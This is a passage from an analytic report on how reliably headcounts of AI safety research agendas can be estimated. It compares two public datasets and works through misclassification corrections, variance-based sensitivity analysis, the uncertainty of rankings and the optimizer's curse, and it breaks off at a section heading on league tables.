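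### Where the two datasets can be compared

Only a few categories in the two datasets match closely enough to compare. I calculated the ratios in the table using the geometric mean of each range.

| Agenda | McAleese | Arb Research | Arb Research ÷ McAleese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL safety (safety of systems trained by reward) | 29 | 20 to 70 | 1.3 |
| AI control | 11 | 5 to 50 | 1.4 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
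| Value learning | 3 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Brain-like AGI safety | 1 | 1 to 5 | 2.2 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | 4 | 10 to 100 | 8 |
| Provably or guaranteed-safe AI | 1 | 10 to 100 | 32 |

Some of the matches are loose. The 2 FTEs for the learning-theoretic agenda come from CORAL, a small group that McAleese lists under agent foundations. The 3 FTEs for value learning come from the Meaning Alignment Institute, which Arb Research lists with several others under "aligning to context".

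Arb Research has the higher figure in all seven cases, by a median factor of 1.7. We should expect this if Arb Research includes people who spend only part of their time on an agenda and McAleese puts most of those people in other categories. Agreement between the datasets is only mildly reassuring, because both rely on public information and so tend to miss people whose work is unpublished.

McAleese counts only one FTE for provably safe AI, at ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. Counting a funder's staff misses the researchers it funds. Arb Research lists ARIA and several other groups under guaranteed-safe AI, including LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. McAleese also lists LawZero, but puts its 10 FTEs under miscellaneous research. Moving them to provably safe AI would raise that count from 1 to 11 and cut the agenda's neglectedness from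 1 to 0.09. The ratio between the two datasets' counts would fall from 32 to about 3 (own calculation).

Arb Research also lists Max Tegmark under guaranteed-safe AI. McAleese puts Tegmark's group under interpretability, with 5 FTEs, and moving it too would bring the count to 16. Someone using McAleese's staff figures could report 1, 11 or 16 people for the same agenda. LawZero could also reasonably be counted under a third agenda, "Scientist AI", which aims to build AI systems that understand the world but do not act in it. Bengio is one of two people the review lists there. The range for that agenda is 1 to 10, so LawZero's ten people could reach the top of it without anyone else.

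For chain-of-thought monitoring, most of the disagreement is about part-time work. McAleese's 4 FTEs are all at one organisation, Geodesic. He lists another group, Aether, with 3 FTEs under the safety of language models, and counting it here instead would bring the total to 7. Besides Aether, Arb Research names 13 individuals, several of whom work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. McAleese puts all the researchers at those companies under other headings.

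If the 13 each spend a tenth of their time on chain-of-thought monitoring, the total is about 8 FTEs. If they all work on it full time, the total is 20 (own calculation). The second figure is surely too high for the people named, because Owain Evans and James Chua also appear under emergent misalignment, and Leo Gao under reverse engineering. The review doesn't claim to name everyone, so the true total could still be above 20. Even a complete list of names would leave a large uncertainty about how much time each person spends on the agenda.

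### Counting papers instead of people

Papers are easier to find than people, and each has a date and a list of authors. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into 11 research categories, putting each paper in the single category that fitted best. The papers dated from January 2022 to July 2024. They found them by searching the companies' websites, and by searching a preprint server for papers with certain terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies.

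Thirty-one papers were about improving human feedback and 19 were about interpretability. Two were about unlearning, which means removing dangerous abilities from a model, and two were about safety by design. None were about AI control or multi-agent safety.

Faulty code had excluded relevant papers from the first version of the study, and the researchers published a corrected version in September 2024. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *IAPS*, shared the study on the forum LessWrong a month later, so the criticism that followed applied to the corrected data. Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, found that about half of his team's output was missing and thought that two papers were wrongly labelled as interpretability.

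Delaney replied that the labels came from an intermediate file, in which a language model had made a first attempt at sorting the papers. The researchers had reviewed these labels, and the final data placed the two papers elsewhere. But the dataset was missing some papers. Conmy listed three, plus two blog posts that he considered equal to some Anthropic updates in the dataset, and two more papers that would count under a broad definition. Delaney explained that the search had missed most of them because their titles lacked the right keywords and the company's website did not link to them. He declined to add them because correcting one company's list by hand would make the comparison between companies inconsistent. He left out the blog posts because the study followed each company's own view of what counts as a paper.

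Adding all seven items would raise interpretability from 19 of 80 papers to 26 of 87, or from 24% to 30% (own calculation). A single label can matter more in a small category. One of the two papers that Conmy mentioned is one of only two under safety by design, so that category would have lost half its papers if the language model's label had been kept.

Paper counts are also a poor guide to how many people work on an agenda. Delaney and colleagues note that companies may keep safety research unpublished for commercial or security reasons, or to avoid the effort of writing it up. Stein-Perlman called counting papers crude because it ignores their quality and misses useful work that isn't in papers.

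The count of work on AI control depends heavily on which sources are used. The three companies had no papers on it in the study, and the three big machine-learning conferences accepted only nine between 2019 and 2026. The *Shallow review* lists 22 outputs on control for 2025 alone, many of them blog posts and preprints, and names Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the groups working on it. Some of this difference is due to growth, because control was a young agenda in 2022. But someone who relied on conference papers would still think that almost nobody works on it.

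### Short fellowships

Even with perfect survey data, analysts would have to decide whom to count, and the growth of research fellowships has made that harder. In these programmes, newcomers spend a few months on a project under an experienced researcher. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people are expected to complete technical fellowships in 2026. If each works full time for three months, they contribute 500 to 625 FTEs (own calculation), about as many as McAleese counted in the entire technical field in 2025. McAleese lists MATS, one of the best-known programmes, with only 20 FTEs.

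Suppose a three-person agenda takes on four fellows for three months. A count during the fellowship gives seven people, a count afterwards gives three, and the average over the year is four. Neglectedness is then 0.14, 0.33 or 0.25 (own calculation), although nobody has miscounted. None of these figures accounts for experience. The three permanent researchers must spend some time supervising, so four fellows may add much less than four trained people would.

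It is also unclear how many fellows stay. MATS reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. If 80% of 2,000 graduates took full-time technical jobs in the field, they would add 1,600 people, more than two and a half times the active FTEs on McAleese's list (own calculation). The real number should be lower, because the field probably cannot absorb that many at once, MATS is unusually prestigious, and some people complete more than one fellowship. But a small agenda can double in size within months of a count if two or three of its former fellows take jobs working on it.

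### Research done by AI systems

AI systems now do part of the research, and neither dataset includes their work. Arb Research heads its section on the large companies with the remark "Not counting the AIs". Whether this omission distorts estimates of neglectedness depends on how the AI labour is distributed across agendas.

Suppose AI tools multiply every researcher's output by the same factor, a, including that of anyone who joins. Total effort is then aN, and under logarithmic returns one more person adds

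k ln(a(N + 1)) − k ln(aN) = k ln(1 + 1/N)

The factor a cancels, so the number of people is still the right thing to count. This holds even if tools help one agenda far more than another, as long as they help everyone on the same agenda equally.

The result changes if a company runs AI agents on an agenda regardless of how many people work on it. If three researchers work alongside agents that do as much as nine more people, a newcomer who brings no extra agents raises total effort by 1/12 instead of 1/3. Counting only the three researchers would then make the agenda look four times as neglected as it is (own calculation). Correcting for this requires knowing how much useful research the agents do, which team pages and LinkedIn profiles do not show.

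## Which errors move a small count most

Coverage errors, classification errors and part-time work can each distort an agenda's headcount. Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input contributes to the uncertainty in a result. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) found in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* that researchers often confuse this with working out how uncertain the result is.

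To compare the three errors, write the headcount as a product:

N = listed people × coverage correction × share of time × category correction

The coverage correction is above 1 if the list omits people. The category correction is above 1 if other headings contain people who belong to this agenda, and below 1 if this heading contains people who belong elsewhere.

| Correction | Assumed 90% range | Recorded error that suggests it |
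|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1 to 2 (2-fold) | A reader's guess that the true total is 50 to 100% above McAleese's |
| Share of time | 0.25 to 1 (4-fold) | The Leverhulme Centre, where perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant |
| Category | 0.32 to 3.2 (10-fold) | Provably safe AI, which has 1 or 11 FTEs depending on where LawZero goes |

These ranges are assumptions suggested by the recorded errors, and nobody has measured them. The ranges for time and category each rest on one striking case, so they may be too wide for a typical agenda.

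### Varying one correction at a time

The simplest method is to vary one input across its range while holding the others at their central values, then repeat for each input. *A Primer on Spreadsheet Analytics* (2008) describes the usual way to chart the results. Each input gets a horizontal bar that runs between the outputs for its low and high values. The bars are sorted with the longest on top, and the resulting funnel shape gives the "tornado chart" its name.

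Suppose the list shows four people and each correction is lognormal. The central values are then 1.41 for coverage, 0.5 for time and 1 for category. These give a central headcount of 2.8 and a neglectedness of 0.35. The table gives the bars (own calculation).

| Correction varied | Headcount | Neglectedness (1/N) | Length of bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 0.9 to 8.9 | 1.12 to 0.11 | 1.01 |
| Share of time | 1.4 to 5.7 | 0.71 to 0.18 | 0.53 |
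| Coverage | 2.0 to 4.0 | 0.50 to 0.25 | 0.25 |

The chart ranks the corrections correctly here, but it understates the uncertainty in the result. Its longest bar covers a tenfold range, but when all three corrections vary, the 90% interval runs from 0.09 to 1.42, a 16-fold range. If all three were at their low ends, neglectedness would be 3.2, almost three times the highest value on the chart (own calculation).

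Saltelli and colleagues repeat a geometric argument from *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* against varying one input at a time. The possible combinations of three inputs fill a cube. Varying one input at a time from the centre reaches the cube's faces but never its corners, and every point tested lies within a sphere that fills about half the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the space.

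The method also misses interactions, which occur when the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, a review of models for valuing flexible investments, point out that even multiplying quantity by price creates an interaction. A headcount is also calculated by multiplying inputs. Moving the share of time across its range changes neglectedness by 1.68 when the category correction is at its low end, but by only 0.17 when it is at its high end (own calculation). The bar of 0.53 is right only when the category correction is at its central value.

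Saltelli and colleagues accept one-at-a-time analysis when a model is linear, because each input then has the same effect everywhere. Taking logarithms makes the headcount linear, since a product becomes a sum:

ln N = ln(listed people) + ln(coverage) + ln(time) + ln(category)

Raising the share of time from 0.25 to 1 multiplies the headcount by four, whatever the other corrections are. The length of each bar in a tornado chart on a log scale therefore doesn't depend on the other corrections, but it still doesn't show that error's share of the uncertainty.

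### Dividing up the variance

When independent quantities are multiplied, the variances of their logs add. Slob (1994), in *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models*, notes that a desk calculator is therefore enough to work out the uncertainty in a product of lognormal inputs, without a Monte Carlo simulation. A 90% range spans 3.29 standard deviations of the log, so each correction contributes a variance of (ln(top/bottom)/3.29)². The first two columns of results below use this formula (own calculation, assuming independent lognormal corrections).

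| Correction | Variance of ln N | Share of variance | First-order index for 1/N | Total index for 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage (2-fold) | 0.04 | 6% | 4% | 9% |
| Share of time (4-fold) | 0.18 | 25% | 19% | 32% |
| Category (10-fold) | 0.49 | 69% | 61% | 76% |

The variances add to 0.71, so the standard deviation of ln N is 0.84 and the 90% interval spans a factor of e^(3.29 × 0.84), or about 16. Multiplying the three ranges instead would give a factor of 80.

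The category error accounts for most of the variance because variance grows with the square of a range's width. On a log scale, its range is 3.3 times as wide as the coverage range, so it contributes 11 times as much variance. To narrow the combined interval, a compiler should therefore start with the widest range. Removing all doubt about coverage alone would reduce the interval only from 16-fold to 15-fold. Knowing everyone's share of time alone would reduce it to 11-fold, and knowing everyone's agenda alone would reduce it to 4.7-fold (own calculation).

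The last two columns of the table give Sobol' indices, the standard measures in variance-based sensitivity analysis, for 1/N itself, where the corrections interact. *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020) explains an input's first-order index as the fraction by which the output's variance would fall, on average, if one could fix that input. The total index adds every interaction involving that input. The first-order indices add up to 84%, and the other 16% of the variance comes from interactions. The total indices add up to more than 100% because each interaction counts towards every input involved.

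According to *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024), the two indices are equal only if the input enters the model as a separate added term, so a single share is enough for ln N. The order of the three errors is the same on both scales.

These shares depend on the assumed ranges. If the category range were 4-fold instead of 10-fold, time and category would each account for 44% of the variance and coverage for 11%. The order might reverse for a large agenda with many uncounted academics. With ranges of 4-fold for coverage, 2-fold for time and 1.2-fold for category, coverage would account for 79% and category for 1% (own calculation, with invented ranges).

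The shares of variance also hold only if the errors are independent, which is doubtful. The compiler often files people elsewhere because the agenda takes up only part of their week. A high category correction would then tend to go with a low average share of time, and the two errors would partly cancel. If their logs have a correlation of −0.5, the combined interval narrows from 16-fold to about 8-fold (own calculation). The variance then can't be fully divided among the three errors, because part of it depends on how these two vary together.

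### Why outsiders swamp a small category

A single multiplier for category errors hides the fact that people misfiled into an agenda come from the rest of the field. Their number therefore depends mostly on the size of the field and hardly at all on the size of the agenda.

Suppose a field has 600 people, three of whom actually work on a particular agenda. The compiler correctly files 90% of the agenda's members and wrongly files 1% of everyone else under it. The table gives the expected numbers (own calculation).

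| | Recorded in the agenda | Recorded elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly in the agenda | 2.7 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Truly elsewhere | 6.0 | 591.0 | 597 |
| Total | 8.7 | 591.3 | 600 |

The compiler has classified 99% of people correctly, yet the agenda appears to have about nine researchers instead of three, and two thirds of those counted don't belong to it. The same error rates affect larger agendas very differently (own calculation).

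| True headcount | Members found | Outsiders added | Recorded headcount | Recorded ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 6.0 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 8.7 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 5.9 | 14.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 90.0 | 5.0 | 95.0 | 0.95 |

At these rates, the list makes agendas with fewer than about 55 people look too large and bigger ones look too small. The agenda with 100 people is 33 times the size of the agenda with three, but it looks only 11 times the size on the list. For the smallest agendas, counting outsiders by mistake affects the total much more than missing members does. Finding every member of the three-person agenda would raise its recorded count by 0.3, while halving the 1% rate at which outsiders are counted would lower it by 3.

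Statisticians call this misclassification bias. Meertens, Diks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms*, warn that an algorithm can be highly accurate on individual cases and still produce badly biased totals. *A Bayesian Approach for Accurate Classification-Based Aggregates* (Meertens, Diks and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of finding webshops among 100,000 companies. The algorithm misses 1% of the webshops and wrongly includes 0.5% of the other companies. If there are 10,000 webshops, it counts 10,350, which is 3.5% too many. If there are only 1,000, it counts 1,485, which is 49% too many (own calculation). A larger dataset does not reduce the relative bias, because the number of wrong inclusions grows with it.

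This model works for counts in which someone sorts hundreds of names or papers one by one, perhaps with a language model. It doesn't work for McAleese's list, because a uniform 1% error rate would put about six people under each heading by mistake, and two of the headings contain only one person each. McAleese assigns whole organisations to headings, so small agendas are more likely to lose members to large headings than to gain people who don't belong.

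### Moving four people at Anthropic

McAleese counts 40 Anthropic researchers under interpretability. Suppose four of them really work on chain-of-thought monitoring, which has only four people listed, all at Geodesic. Moving them would double the headcount for chain-of-thought monitoring from 4 to 8 and halve the agenda's neglectedness from 0.25 to 0.125, but it would reduce the headcount for interpretability by only 3%, from 122 to 118 (own calculation).

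The figure of four is hypothetical but plausible. The list records 85 FTEs across Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. If only 5% of those people work on chain-of-thought monitoring, its true headcount is about twice the recorded one. If 20 of Anthropic's 40 worked on it, the agenda would be six times its recorded size, and interpretability would still have 84% of its recorded headcount (own calculation).

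A coverage error would have to be large to change the count this much. Even if the list omitted one person for every two it included, the count for chain-of-thought monitoring would rise only from 4 to 6. Asking one large employer how its researchers divide among agendas could therefore improve the count of a small agenda more than a long search for unlisted organisations would. The employer's answer would do little to improve the counts of agendas that the large companies don't work on.

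### Correcting for known error rates

If the compiler knows the error rates, simple algebra can undo the bias. Let F be the size of the field, T the agenda's true headcount and R its recorded one. Let s be the share of members whom the compiler files correctly, and q the share of outsiders whom the compiler wrongly includes. Then

R = sT + q(F − T), so T = (R − qF)/(s − q)

For the three-person agenda, R is 8.67, and (8.67 − 6)/0.89 gives back 3. This formula is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from imperfect test results. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) write it with population shares instead of headcounts, and call s the sensitivity and 1 − q the specificity. The formula fails if s equals q, because the record then contains no information about who belongs.

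The correction works poorly for tiny categories because it subtracts one uncertain number from another of similar size. Six of the 8.67 recorded people are outsiders, so a small error in q can wipe out the remainder. Suppose the compiler estimates q by checking 100 randomly chosen outsiders. Finding one misfiled person would give the correct rate of 1%, but the sample could easily contain none or two. The table shows the corrected headcounts, with s kept at 90% (own calculation).

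| Recorded headcount (true) | None of 100 misfiled | One of 100 misfiled | Two of 100 misfiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.7 (3) | 9.6 | 3.0 | −3.8 |
| 14.9 (10) | 16.6 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| 95 (100) | 105.6 | 100.0 | 94.3 |

For the agenda with 100 people, the correction is off by about 6% at worst. For the agenda with three, one name more or less in the check changes the corrected count from three to either ten or a negative number. Even if the rates were known exactly, the corrected count could still be wrong, because the number of misfiled people also varies by chance. If each outsider has an independent 1% chance of being filed under the smaller agenda, its corrected count is negative about 9% of the time (own calculation).

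Medical studies have the same difficulty. Edwards and colleagues apply the formula to results from a rapid HIV test, on which 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa tested positive. The correction reduces the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. The specificity estimate came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. If that person had tested negative, the corrected prevalence would have been 5.7% (own calculation).

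In a more extreme example from Meertens and colleagues' 2019 paper, an algorithm labels 10 of 100 companies as webshops. A very small test suggests that it misses 20% of webshops and wrongly includes 40% of other companies, and correcting the count for these error rates gives −75 webshops.

If the estimate is negative, the assumed error rates can't all be right. If a list records four people out of 600 under an agenda, the share of outsiders it wrongly includes can't exceed 4/600, or 0.67%. Some researchers replace negative estimates with zero, as *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* does for antibody tests. This doesn't help with estimating neglectedness, because 1/0 is undefined. Meertens and colleagues instead use Bayesian inference, which combines the test data with prior assumptions, and rule out error rates that would imply impossible totals.

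The compiler can also work backwards from the record by estimating what share of the people recorded under the agenda belong there, and what share of the people recorded elsewhere do. In the three-person example these shares are 31% and 0.05%, and applying them to the 8.7 and 591.3 recorded people gives 3 again. The result can't be negative, because this method only adds numbers of people.

*Comparing Correction Methods to Reduce Misclassification Bias* (Kloos, Meertens and colleagues, 2021) calls this the calibration estimator and reports that it had the lowest error in most of the situations examined. In one simulation, the smaller of two categories contained 2% of the population, but an uncorrected count put it at 4.8%. With a test set of 1,000 cases, the Rogan-Gladen form was typically off by 0.6 percentage points and the calibration estimator by 0.36. Using the test set's share alone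 gave an error of 0.44 points, so most of the benefit came from checking a random sample by hand.

Calibration suits small agendas because a compiler can check all nine recorded names in an afternoon. Finding the missing members is harder. If the compiler checks 100 people recorded elsewhere and finds one member of the agenda, the estimate rises by about six.

The method also needs new checks when an agenda grows. Meertens and colleagues' 2021 paper shows that the calibration estimator becomes biased when category sizes change, even if the algorithm's error rates stay the same. If the three-person agenda grows to ten while the rest of the field shrinks to keep the total at 600, the list records 14.9 people. Applying last year's shares then gives an estimate of 5 instead of the true 10 (own calculation), while the Rogan-Gladen formula still gives 10 on average.

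Both corrections also need error rates that apply to the people in question. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) points out that the Rogan-Gladen type of correction assumes the same error rates in every group. That assumption is wrong for a list that files people by employer. Such a list almost certainly puts a researcher at Geodesic under the right heading, but it misfiles anyone at Anthropic who doesn't work on interpretability.

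### People who belong to several agendas

Some people have no single correct heading. Official statisticians faced this problem when the US government began letting people report more than one race, because older data allowed only one. *Managing an Identity Crisis* (2008), a guide from the National Center for Education Statistics, describes several ways to convert the new answers into the old categories. Whole assignment puts each person in one group, fractional assignment divides each person among their groups, and all-inclusive assignment counts each person once in every group they belong to. McAleese's list uses whole assignment by employer, while the *Shallow review* is closer to all-inclusive assignment.

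Suppose the four people at Anthropic split their time equally between interpretability and chain-of-thought monitoring. The table shows the result under each rule (own calculation).

| Rule | Chain-of-thought monitoring | Interpretability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole, to the larger agenda | 4 | 122 | 126 |
| Whole, to the smaller agenda | 8 | 118 | 126 |
| Equal fractions | 6 | 120 | 126 |
| All-inclusive | 8 | 122 | 130 |

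The rule for assigning the four people who work on both agendas changes the small agenda's count by up to a factor of two and the large one's by about 3%. Only assigning them in equal fractions gives the right FTEs for both agendas, and it keeps the total at 126. All-inclusive assignment counts these four people twice.

NCES notes that the smallest groups are the most sensitive to the choice of rule. *Transition to the new race/ethnicity data collection standards* compares several rules on 1.79 million records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Fewer than 1% of the people had reported more than one race, but the count of American Indians and Alaska Natives, the smallest group, ranged from 7,173 when these people were assigned to the largest group they had named to 11,093 when they were assigned to the smallest. Dividing each person equally among the groups they had named gave 9,100.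 The count of white people, the largest group, changed by less than 1%.

Splitting each researcher equally across agendas is accurate only if researchers divide their time equally. If the four at Anthropic spend a tenth of their time on chain-of-thought monitoring, the agenda has 4.4 FTEs, and if they spend nine tenths, it has 7.6 (own calculation). For race, statisticians could use a national survey that asked people of several races which one described them best. A similar survey could ask alignment researchers how they divide their week, which would correct both the category and the share of time.

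NCES also describes assigning each person wholly to one group at random. Over thousands of records the errors nearly cancel, but with only four people to place, assigning each at equal odds gives chain-of-thought monitoring its correct total of six just 37.5% of the time (own calculation). Random assignment makes more sense in a simulation, when a person works full time on one agenda but the compiler doesn't know which. If that were true of all four, 1/N would average 0.172 over many runs, compared with 0.167 from counting each of them as half a person (own calculation). The two methods give almost the same neglectedness here, but only the simulation shows that the agenda could have as few as four people or as many as eight.

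## Whether rankings of agendas survive the errors

Someone who mainly wants to know which agendas have the fewest people can tolerate large errors in the counts, as long as the errors don't change the order. Statisticians who rank schools and hospitals have a standard way to check how reliable an order is. *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics* (Marshall and Spiegelhalter, 1998) illustrates it with three imaginary clinics, A, B and C. Their success rates are 4%, 5% and 6%, with 95% confidence intervals of 3% to 5%, 3% to 7% and 3% to 10%. A program drew a plausible true rate for each clinic, ranked the three, and repeated this 10,000 times. C came top in 70% of the rankings, B in 21% and A in 9%, so someone who picks C because of its recorded rate has a 30% chance of being wrong.

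### Nine agendas with published ranges

The same procedure works for headcounts. The table takes nine agendas from the *Shallow review*, chosen to cover most of the sizes it records.

| Agenda | What it works on | FTE range | Median | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-like AGI safety | Safety of AI that works like a human brain | 1 to 5 | 2.2 | 0.49 |
| Natural abstractions | Whether different minds form the same concepts | 1 to 10 | 3.2 | 0.70 |
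| Heuristic explanations | Formal explanations of a network's behaviour that help predict failures | 1 to 10 | 3.2 | 0.70 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Using weaker models to supervise stronger ones | 2 to 20 | 6.3 | 0.70 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Proofs that a safety method works if it has enough resources | 5 to 10 | 7.1 | 0.21 |
| Data poisoning defence | Keeping malicious examples out of training data | 5 to 20 | 10 | 0.42 |
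| Learning dynamics | How structure emerges inside a model during training | 10 to 50 | 22 | 0.49 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | Proving that outputs meet a specification | 10 to 100 | 32 | 0.70 |
| Reverse engineering | Working out the algorithms inside a model | 100 to 200 | 141 | 0.21 |

The medians and σ come from treating each range as the 90% interval of a lognormal distribution, as in the earlier example of an agenda with 1 to 10 people. Arb Research doesn't define its ranges, so this reading is a guess. The calculations also assume that the nine errors are independent. Unless stated otherwise, all figures for these agendas are this report's own calculations under those assumptions.

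One run of the simulation draws a headcount for every agenda and sorts the agendas from smallest to largest. This also sorts them from most to least neglected, because 1/N always falls as N rises. Suppose the draws give natural abstractions 2.1 people, brain-like safety 3.3, weak-to-strong generalisation 4.8, data poisoning defence 6.0 and heuristic explanations 6.8. Natural abstractions then ranks first and heuristic explanations fifth, even though the two have the same published range.

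After many runs, the chance that one agenda really is smaller than another is the share of runs in which it has fewer people. An agenda's rank interval here is the shortest range of consecutive places that covers at least 90% of its results. Its chance of being among the three smallest is the share of runs in which it finishes in the first three places.

Because the errors are independent, the figures below come from direct calculation instead of random draws. A formula gives the exact chance for any pair, and numerical integration gives the other results that a very long simulation would approach.

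### Comparing two agendas at a time

If agendas A and B have medians m_A and m_B, the chance that A is smaller is

Φ( (ln m_B − ln m_A) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given number. For heuristic explanations and weak-to-strong generalisation, the medians are 3.16 and 6.32, so the logs differ by 0.693. The combined standard deviation is √(0.70² + 0.70²), or 0.99. Dividing gives 0.70, and 76% of the curve lies below that.

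| Smaller agenda by median | Larger agenda by median | Chance that the order is right |
|---|---|---|
| Natural abstractions | Heuristic explanations | 50% (equal medians) |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Asymptotic guarantees | 56% |
| Brain-like AGI safety | Natural abstractions | 66% |
| Learning dynamics | Guaranteed-safe AI | 66% |
| Heuristic explanations | Weak-to-strong generalisation | 76% |
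| Data poisoning defence | Learning dynamics | 89% |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Guaranteed-safe AI | 95% |
| Natural abstractions | Learning dynamics | 99% |
| Natural abstractions | Reverse engineering | Over 99.9% |

The nine agendas make 36 pairs. The chance that the ranking puts a pair in the right order is at least 97.5% for 18 pairs, between 86% and 95% for another nine, and 77% or less for the remaining nine.

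The order of two agendas can be clear even when their ranges overlap. Weak-to-strong generalisation (2 to 20) almost certainly has fewer researchers than guaranteed-safe AI (10 to 100), because the order reverses only if the first count is near the top of its range and the second is near the bottom. When two agendas have equally wide ranges, 95% confidence in their order requires their medians to differ by a factor of the range's width (its top divided by its bottom) raised to the power 0.71. That factor is 5.1 for tenfold ranges, 3.1 for fivefold ranges and 1.6 for twofold ranges.

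Assuming a lognormal shape makes little difference. If the counts for heuristic explanations and weak-to-strong generalisation are instead log-uniform within their published ranges, the chance that heuristic explanations has the smaller count is still 76%. It falls to 73% if the distributions are widened so that the published ranges cover only 90% of the probability.

Agendas with identical ranges can't be ranked from those ranges, whatever distribution is assumed within them. Judged by range alone, each of the ten agendas listed at 1 to 10 FTEs has a 10% chance of being the smallest of the ten and a 30% chance of being among the smallest three, so ranking them on that basis is no better than ordering them at random.

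### Places in the whole ranking

| Agenda | Chance of being the smallest | Chance of being among the three smallest | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-like AGI safety | 45% | 95% | 1 to 3 |
| Natural abstractions | 25% | 77% | 1 to 5 |
| Heuristic explanations | 25% | 77% | 1 to 5 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | 5% | 34% | 2 to 7 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Under 1% | 12% | 3 to 6 |
| Data poisoning defence | Under 1% | 5% | 4 to 7 |
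| Learning dynamics | Under 1% | Under 1% | 6 to 8 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | Under 1% | Under 1% | 6 to 8 |
| Reverse engineering | Under 1% | Under 1% | 9 |

Brain-like AGI safety has the lowest median and is more likely than any other agenda to be the smallest, but the probability of that is still below 50%. It is much more likely to be among the three smallest.

The agendas fall into broad tiers by size. Reverse engineering is almost certainly the largest. Learning dynamics and guaranteed-safe AI usually come next, in either order, and the six agendas with the lowest medians are the six smallest in 76% of runs. It is much less clear which three of those six are the smallest. Brain-like AGI safety, natural abstractions and heuristic explanations are the bottom three in only 51% of runs. In most of the other runs, weak-to-strong generalisation replaces one of them.

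The width of an agenda's range also affects where it is likely to rank. Weak-to-strong generalisation and asymptotic guarantees have similar medians, 6.3 and 7.1, but weak-to-strong generalisation is nearly three times as likely to be among the three smallest because its range reaches down to two people. It is also more likely to come seventh or eighth. A funder who wants a short list of agendas that might be tiny should include it, while one who wants agendas that are reliably small should prefer brain-like AGI safety.

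An agenda's average place is 1 plus the sum of the chances that each other agenda is smaller, so the pairwise formula is enough to calculate it. The average is 4.3 for weak-to-strong generalisation and 4.5 for asymptotic guarantees. A table of averages alone would not show that weak-to-strong generalisation could come almost anywhere from second to seventh.

### The agenda that looks most neglected

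Even if the agenda ranked most neglected deserves that rank, its estimated neglectedness is probably too high. Suppose ten agendas have exactly ten researchers each, and a compiler counts the researchers in each with an independent log error of σ = 0.7. Every count is as likely to be too high as too low, but the smallest of the ten will typically be about 3.5, which makes that agenda look 2.9 times as neglected as it is. The largest will typically be about 29.

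The exaggeration grows with the number of agendas compared, because a longer list is more likely to include a count that is extreme by chance. The table shows the median exaggeration for agendas of equal true size (own calculation).

| Agendas compared | σ = 0.7 (tenfold 90% range) | σ = 0.35 (about threefold) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 10 | 2.9 times | 1.7 times |
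| 30 | 4.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 74 | 5.2 times | 2.3 times |

The last row matches the number of agendas in the *Shallow review*.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. The Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest example. Three alternatives each have a true value of zero, and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever chooses that alternative should expect its value to fall short of the estimate by 0.85.

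The disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart. Smith and Winkler's first published figures for this were wrong because of an error in their simulation. For neighbouring alternatives one standard deviation apart, for example, *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) changed the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54. The next table applies the corrected figures to three agendas with σ = 0.7, for which one standard deviation is about a factor of two in headcount. The first and last columns are this report's own calculations.

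| Ratio between neighbouring headcounts | Chance of picking the smallest agenda | Expected disappointment, in standard deviations | Typical exaggeration of its neglectedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all equal) | 33% | 0.85 | 1.8 times |
| 2 | 73% | 0.54 | 1.5 times |
| 4 | 92% | 0.21 | 1.2 times |
| 8 | 98% | 0.07 | 1.05 times |

If three agendas actually have 3, 6 and 12 people, someone who picks the one with the lowest count will pick the smallest about three times in four, but will usually think the chosen agenda is more neglected than it is.

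In the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Gelman stresses that, despite the curse, the highest estimate may still be the best available guide to which option to choose, and that the mistake is to believe the number itself. He agrees with a commenter that the mathematics resembles that of the winner's curse, in which the company that wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost and is likely to lose money on the job.

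If all the counts are equally unreliable, the agenda with the lowest count is still the best guess for the smallest. But using its 1/N directly to compare it with something outside the list, such as a biosecurity project, tends to exaggerate how neglected it is. Shrinking the counts towards a typical size first removes most of that exaggeration. In the ten-way tie it would remove nearly all of it, because the right adjustment is to give every agenda the same size.

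### League tables of schools, surgeons and clinics

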